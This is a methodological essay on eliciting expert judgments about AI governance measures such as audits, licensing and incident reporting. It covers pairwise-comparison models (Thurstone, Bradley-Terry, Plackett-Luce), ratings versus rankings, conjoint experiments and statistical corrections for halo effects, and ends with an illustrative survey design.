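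The general formula, which Thurstone gives in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also shows why comparisons might reduce the general attitude effect:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of choices. The σ's measure how much the impression of each item fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. Thurstone's example is a judge comparing two samples of handwriting. In a generous mood, the judge sees both as better than usual, so r is positive, but the difference between them hardly changes. A general liking for regulation would cancel out in the same way if it raised an expert's opinion of audits and licensing equally.

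Thurstone derived the formula for one person who judges the same pair many times. Applying it to a group requires a further assumption, which he considered safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices". A panel of AI experts may well be split in this way.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A popular alternative replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, its uses now include ranking tennis players and language models. If measures j and k have scores t_j and t_k, the probability that a respondent chooses j is:

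P(j over k) = exp(t_j) / (exp(t_j) + exp(t_k))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

Suppose 30 experts choose the more effective measure in each of three pairs. For each pair, the odds are the winner's votes divided by the loser's, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two measures' scores.

| Pair | Votes | Odds | Difference in scores |
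|---|---|---|---|
| Audits over incident reporting | 20–10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Incident reporting over licensing | 20–10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Audits over licensing | 24–6 | 4 | 1.39 |

The two smaller differences add up to the larger one, so one set of scores fits all three votes: 0.69 for audits, 0 for incident reporting and −0.69 for licensing.

Real votes rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If audits had beaten licensing by only 20–10, no scores would fit exactly. The best-fitting scores would be 0.47 for audits, 0 for incident reporting and −0.47 for licensing, which match each measure's total votes. For example, these scores predict about 18.5 votes for audits against incident reporting and 21.5 against licensing, compared with the 20 that audits received in each.

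The distances between scores show how reliably the panel prefers one measure to another, not how much more risk the preferred measure would remove. Suppose all 30 experts think that audits would cut the risk by 21% and licensing by 20%. All 30 would choose audits, and no finite difference in scores would be large enough to fit that result, even though they expect a difference of only one percentage point. Two measures can also get equal scores, like equal averages, when the panel is split into two camps with strong and opposite opinions.

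The 30–0 case violates a general condition that Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) discuss in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. The model has a unique solution only if, for every way of dividing the list into two groups, somebody preferred an item in the first group to one in the second, and somebody preferred an item in the second to one in the first.

### Fewer than 351 questions

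A list of k measures contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues would make 351 pairs, and the 50 practices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* would make 1,225. Respondents to the second survey spent roughly fifteen seconds on each rating. If each pair took as long, comparing them all would take nearly an hour and a half for the first list and just over five hours for the second.

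One solution is to give each expert only some of the pairs. If 76 experts each judge 30 of the 351 pairs, each pair gets six or seven judgments on average. As Fang and colleagues explain, a common ranking requires the comparisons to form a connected network. Experts don't have to compare audits with content labels directly, for example, if they have compared both with licensing. But 30 choices reveal little about what one expert thinks of 27 measures, so this design provides much less evidence on whether individual experts can tell the measures apart.

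A computer can also choose each pair based on the expert's earlier answers. For example, it can sort the measures by merging short ordered lists into longer ones, which skips any pair whose order already follows from previous choices.

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, respondents see several items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Suppose an expert sees audits, incident reporting, licensing and content labels, and picks audits as the most effective and labels as the least. The expert has ranked audits above the other three measures, and incident reporting and licensing above labels. Two picks have therefore given the order of five of the six pairs, all except incident reporting and licensing. With five measures, two picks give the order of seven of the ten pairs.

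| Task | 27 measures | 50 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair | 351 pairs | 1,225 pairs |
| Sort by merging lists | at most 104 pairs | at most 237 pairs |
| Pick best and worst from sets of four, seeing each measure about three times | 21 sets | 38 sets |

The simplest best-worst score is the number of times a respondent picked a measure as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. The researcher has to vary which measures appear together, since a mediocre measure will score well if it always appears next to weak ones.

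In a forced ranking, the expert puts the whole list in order, as experts did with the policies in the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this task by treating the ranking as a series of choices: the best of 27, then the best of the remaining 26, and so on. Most people are probably surer which measures belong at the top and bottom than whether a measure should be 13th or 14th. Asking for a top ten, as Uuk and colleagues did, shows which measure the expert prefers in 170 of the 351 pairs, without making the expert order the ten or the other 17.

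Near-duplicate measures can distort the results when people choose from more than two options. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. Suppose a panel is evenly divided between audits and licensing as the best measure, and the researcher adds "independent evaluations". The model predicts a third of the votes for each. Licensing would more likely keep its half, while audits and evaluations get a quarter each because the same people like both. Audits would then seem half as popular as licensing, although nobody's opinion had changed.

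### Ratings against rankings

Forced ranking makes every respondent appear to discriminate between measures, because the ranks from 1 to 27 have the same spread whoever assigns them. A wider spread than in ratings is therefore not evidence that a comparative format, including best-worst scaling, works better. Better evidence would be that people give the same answers when asked again, or that their answers are more closely related to something outside the questionnaire.

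The best-known experiment on this question used the 1980 General Social Survey, a large US opinion survey in which some respondents ranked desirable qualities in children and others rated them. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), found that the two methods gave a similar order of preferences for the whole group. But in the rankings, people who valued conformity, such as obedience and good manners, tended to put less value on self-direction, such as curiosity and sound judgment, while in the ratings the two were almost unrelated.

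In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) suspected that some people avoided hard choices by rating everything highly. They examined 468 respondents who had rated 13 qualities on a five-point scale. About 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and 42% gave at least nine the same rating. More educated respondents varied their ratings more, which is mildly encouraging for surveys of experts. But parents didn't vary theirs more than people without children, so a personal connection to the topic doesn't guarantee careful distinctions.

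Krosnick and Alwin then gradually removed the respondents who distinguished least among the qualities. The correlation between the two values went from −0.12 in the full sample to −0.47 among people who had given fewer than eight qualities the same rating, which made the ratings look much more like rankings. They concluded in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988) that ranking may be the better method.

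That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. In a ranking, one quality can rise only if another falls, which pushes the correlations down whatever people believe, so ratings that become more like rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. Keeping only people whose ratings vary could also make the correlation more negative, since it favours those who rate one value high and the other low. But if this fully explained the change, the variances of the two values should have grown as well, and they didn't. The relation with education is more persuasive, because education isn't part of either format. Its association with self-direction more than doubled in size, from 0.15 to 0.35, as the less discriminating respondents were excluded.

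Removing only the people who gave all 13 qualities the same rating had almost no effect on the correlation, which stayed at −0.12. Most of the change came from removing people who had made only a few distinctions. A researcher who cleans an AI survey by deleting only the respondents who rate every measure the same may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

*Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences* reports that later comparisons of ratings and rankings have had mixed results. The study, which covered work values in the Netherlands, found two similar groups of respondents in both formats. Its method can also identify groups that appear in only one format. The format may therefore matter a lot for some people and little for others.

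Ratings may often be enough for a policymaker who wants only a panel's overall order of preference. The ratings and top-ten choices that Uuk and colleagues collected gave broadly similar orders. The case for comparisons is stronger when the policymaker wants to know what individual experts think, or which of several highly rated measures should come first.

### Choosing between packages

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option by several features, vary the features at random, and ask people to choose. Because the variation is random, the researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

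In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran such an experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 members of the public in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the USA. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, chose one proposal from each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

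Respondents chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This understates their preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those pairs can't show a preference between aims. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The differences between governments and firms, and between national and international rules, were about a quarter as large.

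Even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People who chose safety over innovation were therefore mostly not rejecting regulation that promotes innovation, though someone who saw only their choices might have concluded that they were.

Lundgren and Tallberg still consider the choices more informative than the ratings, because people in different countries use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents, for example, rated all proposals higher than respondents elsewhere did. Choices remove this difference, since the average proposal wins half the time in every country, but they would also remove it if Chinese respondents really did support every proposal more.

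People can also take shortcuts when choosing. Respondents picked the first proposal in the pair 55.8% of the time, as would happen if about 12% of answers went to it automatically and the rest were split evenly. Placing proposals in random order keeps this bias from favouring any feature, but automatic answers would still carry no information about policy. The preference for government authority also grew by three to four points when a block of questions came later in the survey, an increase about as large as the average preference.

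The respondents were citizens stating their preferences, not experts judging what would work. Nicoli and Lappe (2025) tried the method on busy specialists in a pilot reported in *European Green Industrial Policy at a Crossroads*. They invited about 700 people who had attended the 2024 annual meeting of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, to choose between packages of EU climate or industrial policy. Only 49 (7%) took part. The survey took about six minutes and had three pairs per topic, yet some respondents complained that the options were too complex.

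Nicoli and Lappe did find some clear preferences. For example, experts were about 18 percentage points less favourable to packages that put fiscal discipline before the energy transition. But Nicoli and Lappe found no difference in support between focusing the EU budget on decarbonization and focusing it on competitiveness. As they point out, this could mean that the experts were divided or indifferent.

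The climate experiment recorded only 104 choices, made by 38 people. Nicoli and Lappe count the 208 evaluated packages as their effective sample, but the packages were compared in pairs, and choosing one package in a pair means rejecting the other. A choice experiment on 27 AI governance measures would need many more experts or much more of each expert's time.

### Nine grants, valued twice

Respondents can also say how many times better one thing is than another. Nuño Sempere (2022) tried this in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Six researchers compared 15 documents, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

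The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. The gap between the most and least valuable document was about five orders of magnitude for one researcher and more than twelve for another. Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One valued a document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth, which makes the first worth 400 times the fourth. When he compared the first and fourth directly, he put the ratio at 33.

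Sempere's software used a sorting procedure so that nobody could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This saves time, but it also makes random answers harder to detect, because someone who answered the sorting questions at random would still produce a consistent order. Only the sizes of their ratios could reveal the problem.

A later exercise, closer to AI governance, was *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, which Sempere published in September 2022. Six researchers who knew the field valued nine grants by Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, including grants for research on the global politics of AI and for a series of policy seminars. They were asked to judge how much difference each grant had made and to give ranges instead of single numbers.

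Five of the six participants used two methods. They compared pairs with the same software, and they also made estimates using a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and each reference grant with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. At the top of the tree, they estimated the percentage by which that year of work reduced existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. One participant's estimate was 0.03%.

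If a person gives two 90% ranges for the same quantity, the ranges should nearly always overlap, but in 19 of 45 cases they didn't. All five participants had at least one such case, and three had five or six.

Many of these researchers gave most of the total value to a single grant and almost none to several others. After seeing both sets of results, one gave 71% of the value to the grant for research on AI politics, 3.3 times as much as to the next best. But telling measures apart requires stable reasons, and many of these differences depended on which method the researcher had just used. The researchers spent only two to three hours on the whole exercise, so more careful work might have produced more stable answers.

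Their estimates became more similar after an hour of discussion. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may converge by sharing knowledge or by giving in to social pressure. He recommends slower methods for important decisions, such as modelling each step by which a grant could have an effect.

### Orders that nobody holds

Forced choices can produce a difference between measures that most experts consider equal. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts see no difference between audits and licensing, and the other ten split evenly. If the 90 guess at random, the result will be close to 50–50, which correctly shows no overall preference. But if all 90 pick audits because the name is more familiar, audits win 95–5, and the Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.9. Researchers can avoid this by letting respondents answer "no difference". Fang and colleagues describe versions of the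 Bradley-Terry model that handle ties.

An expert's choices can also form a circle, such as preferring audits to incident reporting, incident reporting to licensing, and licensing to audits. Someone who chooses at random will produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three measures, so an expert whose rate is close to that probably has no stable opinion. A few circles may be slips when comparing measures that the expert considers about equal. Circles can also reflect changing criteria, as when the expert thinks about finding dangers when comparing one pair and about enforcement powers when comparing another.

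A panel can go in circles even if every member is perfectly consistent:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing |
| Expert B | Incident reporting | Licensing | Audits |
| Expert C | Licensing | Audits | Incident reporting |

Audits beat incident reporting 2–1, incident reporting beats licensing 2–1, and licensing beats audits 2–1. All three measures get the same Bradley-Terry score, as if the experts had been guessing. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce a pattern like this. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) adds terms to the model that make one team more or less likely to beat another than you would expect from their skills alone. For a small expert panel, it is simpler to look at each person's choices before combining them.

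An expert's choices can be consistent and still reflect which measures the expert likes. An expert who dislikes government compulsion might choose the more voluntary measure in every pair, which would produce a perfectly consistent ranking without any thought about effectiveness. Thurstone's students ranked all four sex offences as more serious than every property offence, and he made clear that his scale measured perceived seriousness, not objective consequences. As with ratings, a researcher can check whether choices reflect liking by asking about the same measures for two different harms.

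### Finding the zero

The Bradley-Terry model predicts choices from the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. Wu and colleagues describe two common conventions for settling on one set of scores: making them add up to zero, or setting one item's score to zero. A panel that expects audits, incident reporting and licensing to cut the risk by 40%, 30% and 20% could make exactly the same choices as one that expects 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.2%. A third panel could also make those choices while believing that all three measures do harm and that audits do the least. Comparisons between measures therefore can't show whether all of them work or none does, which a government needs to know before it adopts any.

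Researchers can give the scale a meaningful zero by adding "no new measure" to the list. Suppose that in the opening example licensing beats this option 25–5. The natural logarithm of 25/5 is 1.61, so with "no new measure" at zero, licensing scores 1.61, incident reporting 2.30 and audits 3.00. All three scores are positive, which means the panel prefers each measure to no new measure. An expert's general attitude to regulation will strongly influence choices that involve the new option. This is partly an advantage, because it keeps much of that attitude separate from the differences between the measures.

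The "no new measure" option is less useful if hardly anyone picks it. Only 4.5% of the answers in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* expressed disagreement, and if a similar panel never chose "no new measure", the model couldn't estimate a finite distance between it and the other options. Wu and colleagues also show that a poorly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to all the other scores. They recommend scores that add up to zero, which still let a researcher compare the measures with each other. Even a well-placed zero only separates the measures that the panel prefers to no new measure from those it doesn't, and can't be read as an amount of risk.

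To convert the scores into estimates of risk reduction, the researcher can ask the panel for numerical estimates of two measures and use a straight line through them to estimate the rest. Suppose audits score 0.69, incident reporting 0 and licensing −0.69, and the panel estimates that audits would cut the risk by 30% and licensing by 10%. Incident reporting is halfway between them, so its estimate is 20%. This method assumes that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in risk, which is doubtful because the scale measures how reliably people choose one measure over another. For example, content labels with a score of −2 would be estimated to raise the risk by 9%, even if no expert had said they would raise it at all. A numerical estimate for a third measure would show whether the line is reasonable. The two reference measures should also have widely separated scores, because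 an error in either estimate changes the slope more when the scores are close together.

Sempere's tree needed only one number at the top, 0.03%, because the participants had already said how many times more valuable one grant was than another. Doubling that number would double the estimated effect of every grant. Such numbers are hard to estimate. When Sempere made two quick estimates of how much the grant recipient working on AI politics reduced existential risk, he got 0.081% using single numbers and 0.52% using ranges.

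An anchor can also bring back the original problem of measures being rated alike. If the experts reliably choose audits over licensing but give both 20% when asked for numbers, the line is flat, and every measure on the list gets an estimate of 20%.

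## Other survey designs and statistical corrections

Many surveys still have to ask for numbers, because a policymaker who knows only that experts prefer audits to licensing can't tell whether either would remove much risk. Researchers can make the numbers more informative by changing the questions, and can correct some problems after collecting the answers. Hardly anyone has tried these methods with AI experts, so most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, consumer research and personality tests.

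### Fewer measures and more specific questions

A shorter list gives respondents less reason to straightline. If 76 experts each rate eight measures chosen at random from 27, chance decides who rates what, so no measure benefits from more lenient raters. The evidence that shorter lists help is mixed. Ito and Kashima found that ratings varied more when people made them in separate tasks, but those people were rating several qualities of one text. Shorter lists also make the results less precise. In this example, each measure gets about 23 ratings instead of 76, which nearly doubles its standard error, and only about six experts rate any given pair of measures. It is therefore better to have every expert rate the few most important measures and assign the rest at random.

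Experts may also rate measures alike because they read only "an AI catastrophe" and each imagine a different one, or just rate a measure's reputation. Surveys can address this by describing a specific threat scenario, which could be that criminals steal a model from its developer and use it to make a pathogen. The best evidence for this remedy is that the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues in 2024 gave safety drills very different ratings for different risks. The drawback is that each answer applies to only one scenario, so calculating a measure's overall effect requires an estimate of each scenario's share of the total risk. For example, if theft makes up 40% of the total risk and audits would cut that part by 2%, while careless releases make up the other 60% and audits would cut that part by 30%, audits would cut the total risk by 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30%, or 18.8%.

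Researchers can also ask experts about each step by which a measure would prevent a catastrophe, which makes it harder to answer from a general feeling about regulation. Suppose an expert thinks that half of all catastrophes would start with a danger that an audit could reveal, that auditors would notice 60% of these dangers, and that somebody would act on half of the warnings. Audits would then prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, of catastrophes. Suppose the expert also thinks that smaller incidents precede 40% of catastrophes, that companies would report half of these incidents, and that the authorities would respond in time to 30% of the reports. Incident reporting would then prevent 6%. The same expert might have written 20% for both measures if asked only for the totals.

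This triples the number of questions and can magnify the effect of a respondent's general attitude. Someone whose estimates for three steps are each 20% too high ends up with a combined estimate that is 73% too high (1.2³ = 1.73). The steps can also leave something out, such as companies behaving better because they expect an audit. Researchers should also ask for a direct estimate and show respondents any large difference between it and the combined one.

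The closest evidence on splitting up a question comes from political polls. In 2017, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether the sexual misconduct allegations against Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that such voters probably meant they supported him anyway. In their experiments, people exaggerated the change in their opinion much less if they could first state their opinion.

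To measure how information changes people's opinions, Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion and then for what it would have been without the information. People sometimes misjudged what they would have thought, but the difference between their two answers was consistently closer to the results of randomized experiments than their direct reports of change were. A survey on AI measures could similarly ask for the probability of a harm without audits and then with them, instead of asking how much audits would help. Whether this works as well for risks as for opinions is untested.

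### Approval, reasons and points

Some experts may rate a measure as effective to show that they support it. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes three experiments by David Gal and Derek Rucker on this habit, which they call response substitution. In one, people read about Anne, who had bought a $250 fondue set for a dinner and never used it again. They rated her as more intelligent if they could first rate how wasteful she was. In another, people imagined excellent food and service at a restaurant and then rated its décor. Those who thought their answer might convey their opinion of the restaurant rated the décor less favourably if they knew they could add comments later.

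An AI survey can therefore ask whether a government should adopt each measure, separately from how much the measure would reduce risk. This adds one short question per measure. If the approval question comes first, respondents may reuse their answer when they rate effectiveness, so it may be better to tell them at the start that the approval question is coming and ask it at the end.

A separate approval question can't help if liking a measure has changed what the expert believes about it. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* covers a study in which over 2,800 US adults predicted economic statistics, some with a $2 bonus for a correct answer. A bonus should make people less partisan if they are exaggerating to make a political point, but, as the headline indicates, the study did not find that exaggeration was to blame. Experts who approve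 of audits may likewise sincerely overestimate them. (Nobody can pay experts for accuracy about catastrophes that may never happen.)

Asking respondents to write their reasons before giving a number makes it harder for them to pick the number first and justify it afterwards, although they can still choose one in their heads before they write. The nuclear study by Williams and colleagues had no comparison group without written explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved the estimates. Explanations also take time for respondents to write and for researchers to read.

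Asking experts to divide a fixed budget of points addresses their habit of rating every measure highly. Suppose an expert thinks that eight measures together would cut the risk by 40%, and divides 100 points among them according to how much each contributes. If audits get 30 points, their share of the cut is 12 percentage points. Most of the evidence for this method is evidence for comparative formats in general.

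Asking experts to divide points among measures brings back the problem of how to split credit between measures that overlap or depend on each other. An equal split is also hard to interpret, because it could come from an expert who finds the measures equally useful or from one who hasn't thought about them and gives the easiest answer.

### Questions with a predictable answer

Researchers don't know how much audits would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but they can include control items for which they know roughly what a careful expert should answer.

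A survey can include a measure that has no plausible way of reducing the named harm, such as content labels when the harm comes from a stolen model. An expert who thinks about mechanisms should answer about 0%. Researchers should first ask a few specialists whether the measure could reduce the harm, because experts may see a way that the researchers missed.

A survey can also ask about two measures that differ only in strength. One version might require audits of every developer with a dangerous model, while the other requires audits of only half of them. If the developers are equally risky, the second version should cut the risk by about half as much, or less if criminals can switch to a developer that nobody audits. A supporter of regulation might rate the stricter version a little higher but has no particular reason to double the rating. It is best to show the two versions to different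 people, since anyone who sees both can guess what the researcher is looking for.

The third is a repeated item. A careful expert should give about the same answer both times, but so would someone who gives every measure 20%. Repeating an item can therefore expose random answers but not straightlining.

| Type of respondent | Irrelevant measure | Half-strength version | Repeated item |
|---|---|---|---|
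| Considers mechanisms | About 0% | About half the cut, or less | About the same |
| Follows a general attitude | Similar to other measures | Similar to full strength | About the same |
| Straightlines | Same as other measures | Same as full strength | Same, if the habit persists |
| Answers at random | Any number | Unrelated to strength | Often different |

The second and third rows are nearly identical. To tell them apart, researchers can add a measure that loosens regulation, such as exempting small developers from safety tests. Supporters of regulation should expect it to raise the risk, while a straightliner will say it cuts the risk by 20%, like everything else. All these items take up respondents' time, and some experts may be annoyed to find an obviously useless measure on the list.

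### Subtracting the respondent's average

The easiest way to correct for a general attitude after a survey is centring, which means subtracting each respondent's mean from their answers. Suppose one expert expects four measures to cut the risk by 50%, 40%, 30% and 40%, and another expects 20%, 10%, 0% and 10%. After centring, both experts have the scores 10, 0, −10 and 0. These scores no longer show that the first expert thinks all four measures work well, while the second thinks the third measure does nothing.

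The negative correlations that centring creates follow from the fact that each person's centred scores add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. For k measures with equal variance s² and an average correlation of r:

0 = ks² + k(k − 1)rs²

r = −1/(k − 1)

The distortion is large for four measures (−0.33) but small for 27 (−0.04). Psychologists call scores with a fixed total per person ipsative. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* points out that the covariances of such scores with any outside variable must also sum to zero. In the nuclear study, experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies on average. Centring would erase that finding, and any remaining effect of experience would have to be positive for some policies and negative for others.

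Centring works especially badly when respondents rate different sets of measures. Suppose two experts both give audits 30%. One also rates two other measures at 30%, so audits get a centred score of 0. The other happens to be assigned two weak measures and rates both at 5%, so audits get a centred score of 16.7.

A multilevel model avoids this problem. It divides each answer, as before, into an overall average, a respondent level, a measure effect and a remainder, but it estimates all the parts together and treats the respondent levels as draws from a distribution. It therefore accounts for which measures each expert saw. It also keeps the overall average, so the results still show whether the panel thinks the measures work. The respondent level is still just as hard to interpret.

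Researchers can also let the model estimate how strongly each expert distinguishes between measures:

x_ij = m + a_i + c_i b_j + e_ij

Here b_j is how far measure j lies above or below the panel's average, and c_i is how strongly expert i's ratings follow these differences. An expert with a c_i of 0 doesn't follow them at all, and one with a c_i of 2 doubles them. But c_i doesn't measure competence, because an expert who has good reasons to disagree with the panel will also get a low or negative value.

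Ito and Kashima built a multilevel model for halo effects, with an extra term for each worker's overall impression of each text. They used ratings from five to ten workers, who rated all the criteria together, to predict the average of 100 ratings that workers had made one criterion at a time. For the restaurant reviews, the full model always predicted overall quality better than a model without the impression term. With ten workers, the correlation was 0.60 instead of 0.31. For the separate qualities of the job profiles, the full model was less reliable and sometimes did worse than the simpler one. That is discouraging for a survey of AI measures, which would use the correction to separate effectiveness from cost and feasibility.

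A factor model with a general factor allows an attitude to affect some measures more than others:

x_ij = m_j + l_j g_i + e_ij

The general factor g_i is expert i's overall tendency to give high ratings, and the loading l_j is how much that tendency affects measure j. The factor might raise an expert's ratings of licensing by 15 points and of labels by only 5. A plain respondent level can't represent this difference because it shifts all of an expert's ratings equally. Researchers can add further factors for related measures, such as audits and capability tests. Some evidence for this approach comes from workplace feedback. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) cites a study in which ratings corrected with a special bias factor matched other assessments of the same qualities as closely as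 forced-choice scores did.

However, the general factor might reflect confidence in government inspectors instead of a liking for regulation, in which case removing it would remove a relevant belief. Researchers can make the factor easier to interpret by including the approval questions and the irrelevant measure in the model. If these also load highly on the factor, it is more likely to be an attitude. A model with many loadings also needs more respondents than most AI expert panels have.

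### Comparable scores from forced choices

Forced choices have the same problem as centring if researchers add up the ranks, because everyone's total is the same. In *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) developed a model that can recover scores that are comparable between people. They designed it for personality tests, in which people choose between statements such as "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail". In an AI survey, the traits could be an expert's confidence in inspections and in information sharing, with several statements about each.

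Their model turns every ranking into pairwise choices and builds on Thurstone's assumption that people pick whichever item appeals to them more at that moment. The probability of choosing statement i, which reflects trait a, over statement k, which reflects trait b, is:

P(i over k) = Φ[(d + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²)]

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and η_a and η_b are the respondent's two traits. The λ's show how strongly each statement reflects its trait, d is the difference in the statements' general appeal, and the ψ²'s are the variances of everything else that affects the choice.

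An expert might be asked to choose between two favourable statements, such as "auditors would find most dangers" and "incident reports would reveal most dangers". If the λ's are equal, adding the same amount to both traits doesn't affect the choice, so the choice shows only which kind of measure the expert trusts more. If the second statement is instead "companies would hide most incidents", an expert who trusts both kinds of measure will tend to choose the statement about auditors, and one who doubts both will tend to choose the statement about hidden incidents. This choice provides information about the sum of the two traits, so researchers can estimate the level of each trait from a questionnaire with both types of pair.

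Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this with simulated respondents whose true traits they knew. With two positively correlated traits and only favourable statements, the estimated scores correlated at about 0.35 with the true ones. When there were both favourable and unfavourable statements, the correlation was about 0.87 with 12 statements per trait and 0.92 with 24. Having more traits also helped. With five traits and statements in groups of three, reliability was about 0.75 even when all the statements were favourable.

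They also gave 438 volunteers a real personality questionnaire in both formats. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the trait, but the reliability of the forced-choice scores was about 0.1 lower, because ratings on a five-point scale contain more information than the same number of choices.

Schulte and colleagues later ran simulations with statements that reflected the traits less strongly, as in a widely used personality test. Reliability was too low in most realistic conditions. They also examined each person's average across all traits, which in an AI survey would be the expert's general confidence in regulation. When all the statements were favourable, the estimated averages never correlated above 0.85 with the true ones, even under the best conditions with 30 traits.

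Unfavourable statements solve this problem, but Schulte and colleagues warn that job applicants can easily pick the more flattering statement when a pair contains one favourable and one unfavourable statement. Supporters of regulation could similarly pick whichever statement favours regulation, without considering how auditors or incident reports work. The model's scores would then be comparable, but they would mostly measure respondents' general attitude to regulation.

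### Effectiveness, cost and viability from different sources

Another way to prevent a halo effect is to have different people judge different qualities. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, do this in a method for choosing packages of AI policies. They tested it on three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Each package gets a score:

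F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support, and the other letters are weights that the user chooses. Language models estimate M by rewriting short stories about the harm as if the package were in force, and rating how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. The four authors rated costs themselves. Members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure and how much priority it deserved, and D is the product of the two average ratings. A search program then looks for high-scoring packages.

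The three scores come from different sources, so one person's liking for a measure can't raise all of them. But the data only partly separate cost from viability, because the cost scale runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and then uses 4 for measures that are legally or technically infeasible. A 4 from a single author was enough to make a measure "nonviable". Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the scale combines legal, political and technical viability with cost.

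All nine government measures against sensationalism were nonviable, including a national campaign to raise awareness of AI-generated news, but a government awareness campaign against political manipulation got the lowest possible cost. Cost means the burden on whoever takes the action, so a government order that companies and publishers check facts has a cost of 1, while publishers checking all their stories has a cost of 3. A policymaker who wanted to know the total cost to society would need a different measure.

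The public's ratings of agreement and priority largely duplicate each other. Across measures, the average ratings correlate at 0.84 for political manipulation, 0.61 for unemployment and 0.82 for sensationalism. Multiplying the two mostly counts approval twice, and neither shows whether a legislature would pass the measure.

The method scores effectiveness separately from the other judgments, but for whole packages rather than single measures. When all three weights were equal, the chosen packages contained one or two measures and lowered severity by an average of 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm counted, they contained 11 measures on average and lowered it by 1.76 points. One good measure may achieve most of what 11 can, or the language model may write a milder story whenever it gets any policy at all. Adding an irrelevant measure would help distinguish these explanations,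 as it would with human experts.

### An illustrative survey of eight measures

The following design is an untested illustration. It covers security standards for stored models, identity checks on customers, content labels, audits, licensing, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and filters on what a model will answer.

The survey uses two scenarios with the same harm, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In the theft scenario, criminals steal a model and run it on their own computers to help make the pathogen. In the misuse scenario, they use the same model through the developer's ordinary paid service. Security standards for stored models should help only against theft, customer checks only against misuse, and content labels against neither.

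Each of 120 experts judges these three measures and a random three of the other five in both scenarios, making 12 estimates in total. Each of the other five measures gets 72 raters, and any two of them share 36 raters. The scenarios and measures appear in random order, with one measure per screen. For audits, half of the raters read that the law covers all developers, and the other half read that it covers only 50% of developers.

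For each measure, experts first write down the step at which it would stop the criminals, or "none". They then answer the question, "Of 1,000 such attempts, 100 would succeed without this measure. How many would succeed with it?" An answer of 80 means a 20% cut. Fixing the number at 100 removes differences in baseline risk, and experts can answer more than 100 if they think a measure would backfire. Experts read in the introduction that they can say at the end which measures they support and how they feel about regulating AI in general. Two weeks later, they repeat their estimates for their three randomly assigned measures in one scenario.

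The main analysis calculates a contrast for each expert by adding two differences. The first is how much larger the cut from security standards is for theft than for misuse. The second is how much larger the cut from customer checks is for misuse than for theft. The table shows three hypothetical experts, with all cuts in percent.

| | Theft: security | Theft: checks | Theft: labels | Misuse: security | Misuse: checks | Misuse: labels | Contrast |
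|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers mechanisms | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| General attitude only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Some of both | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

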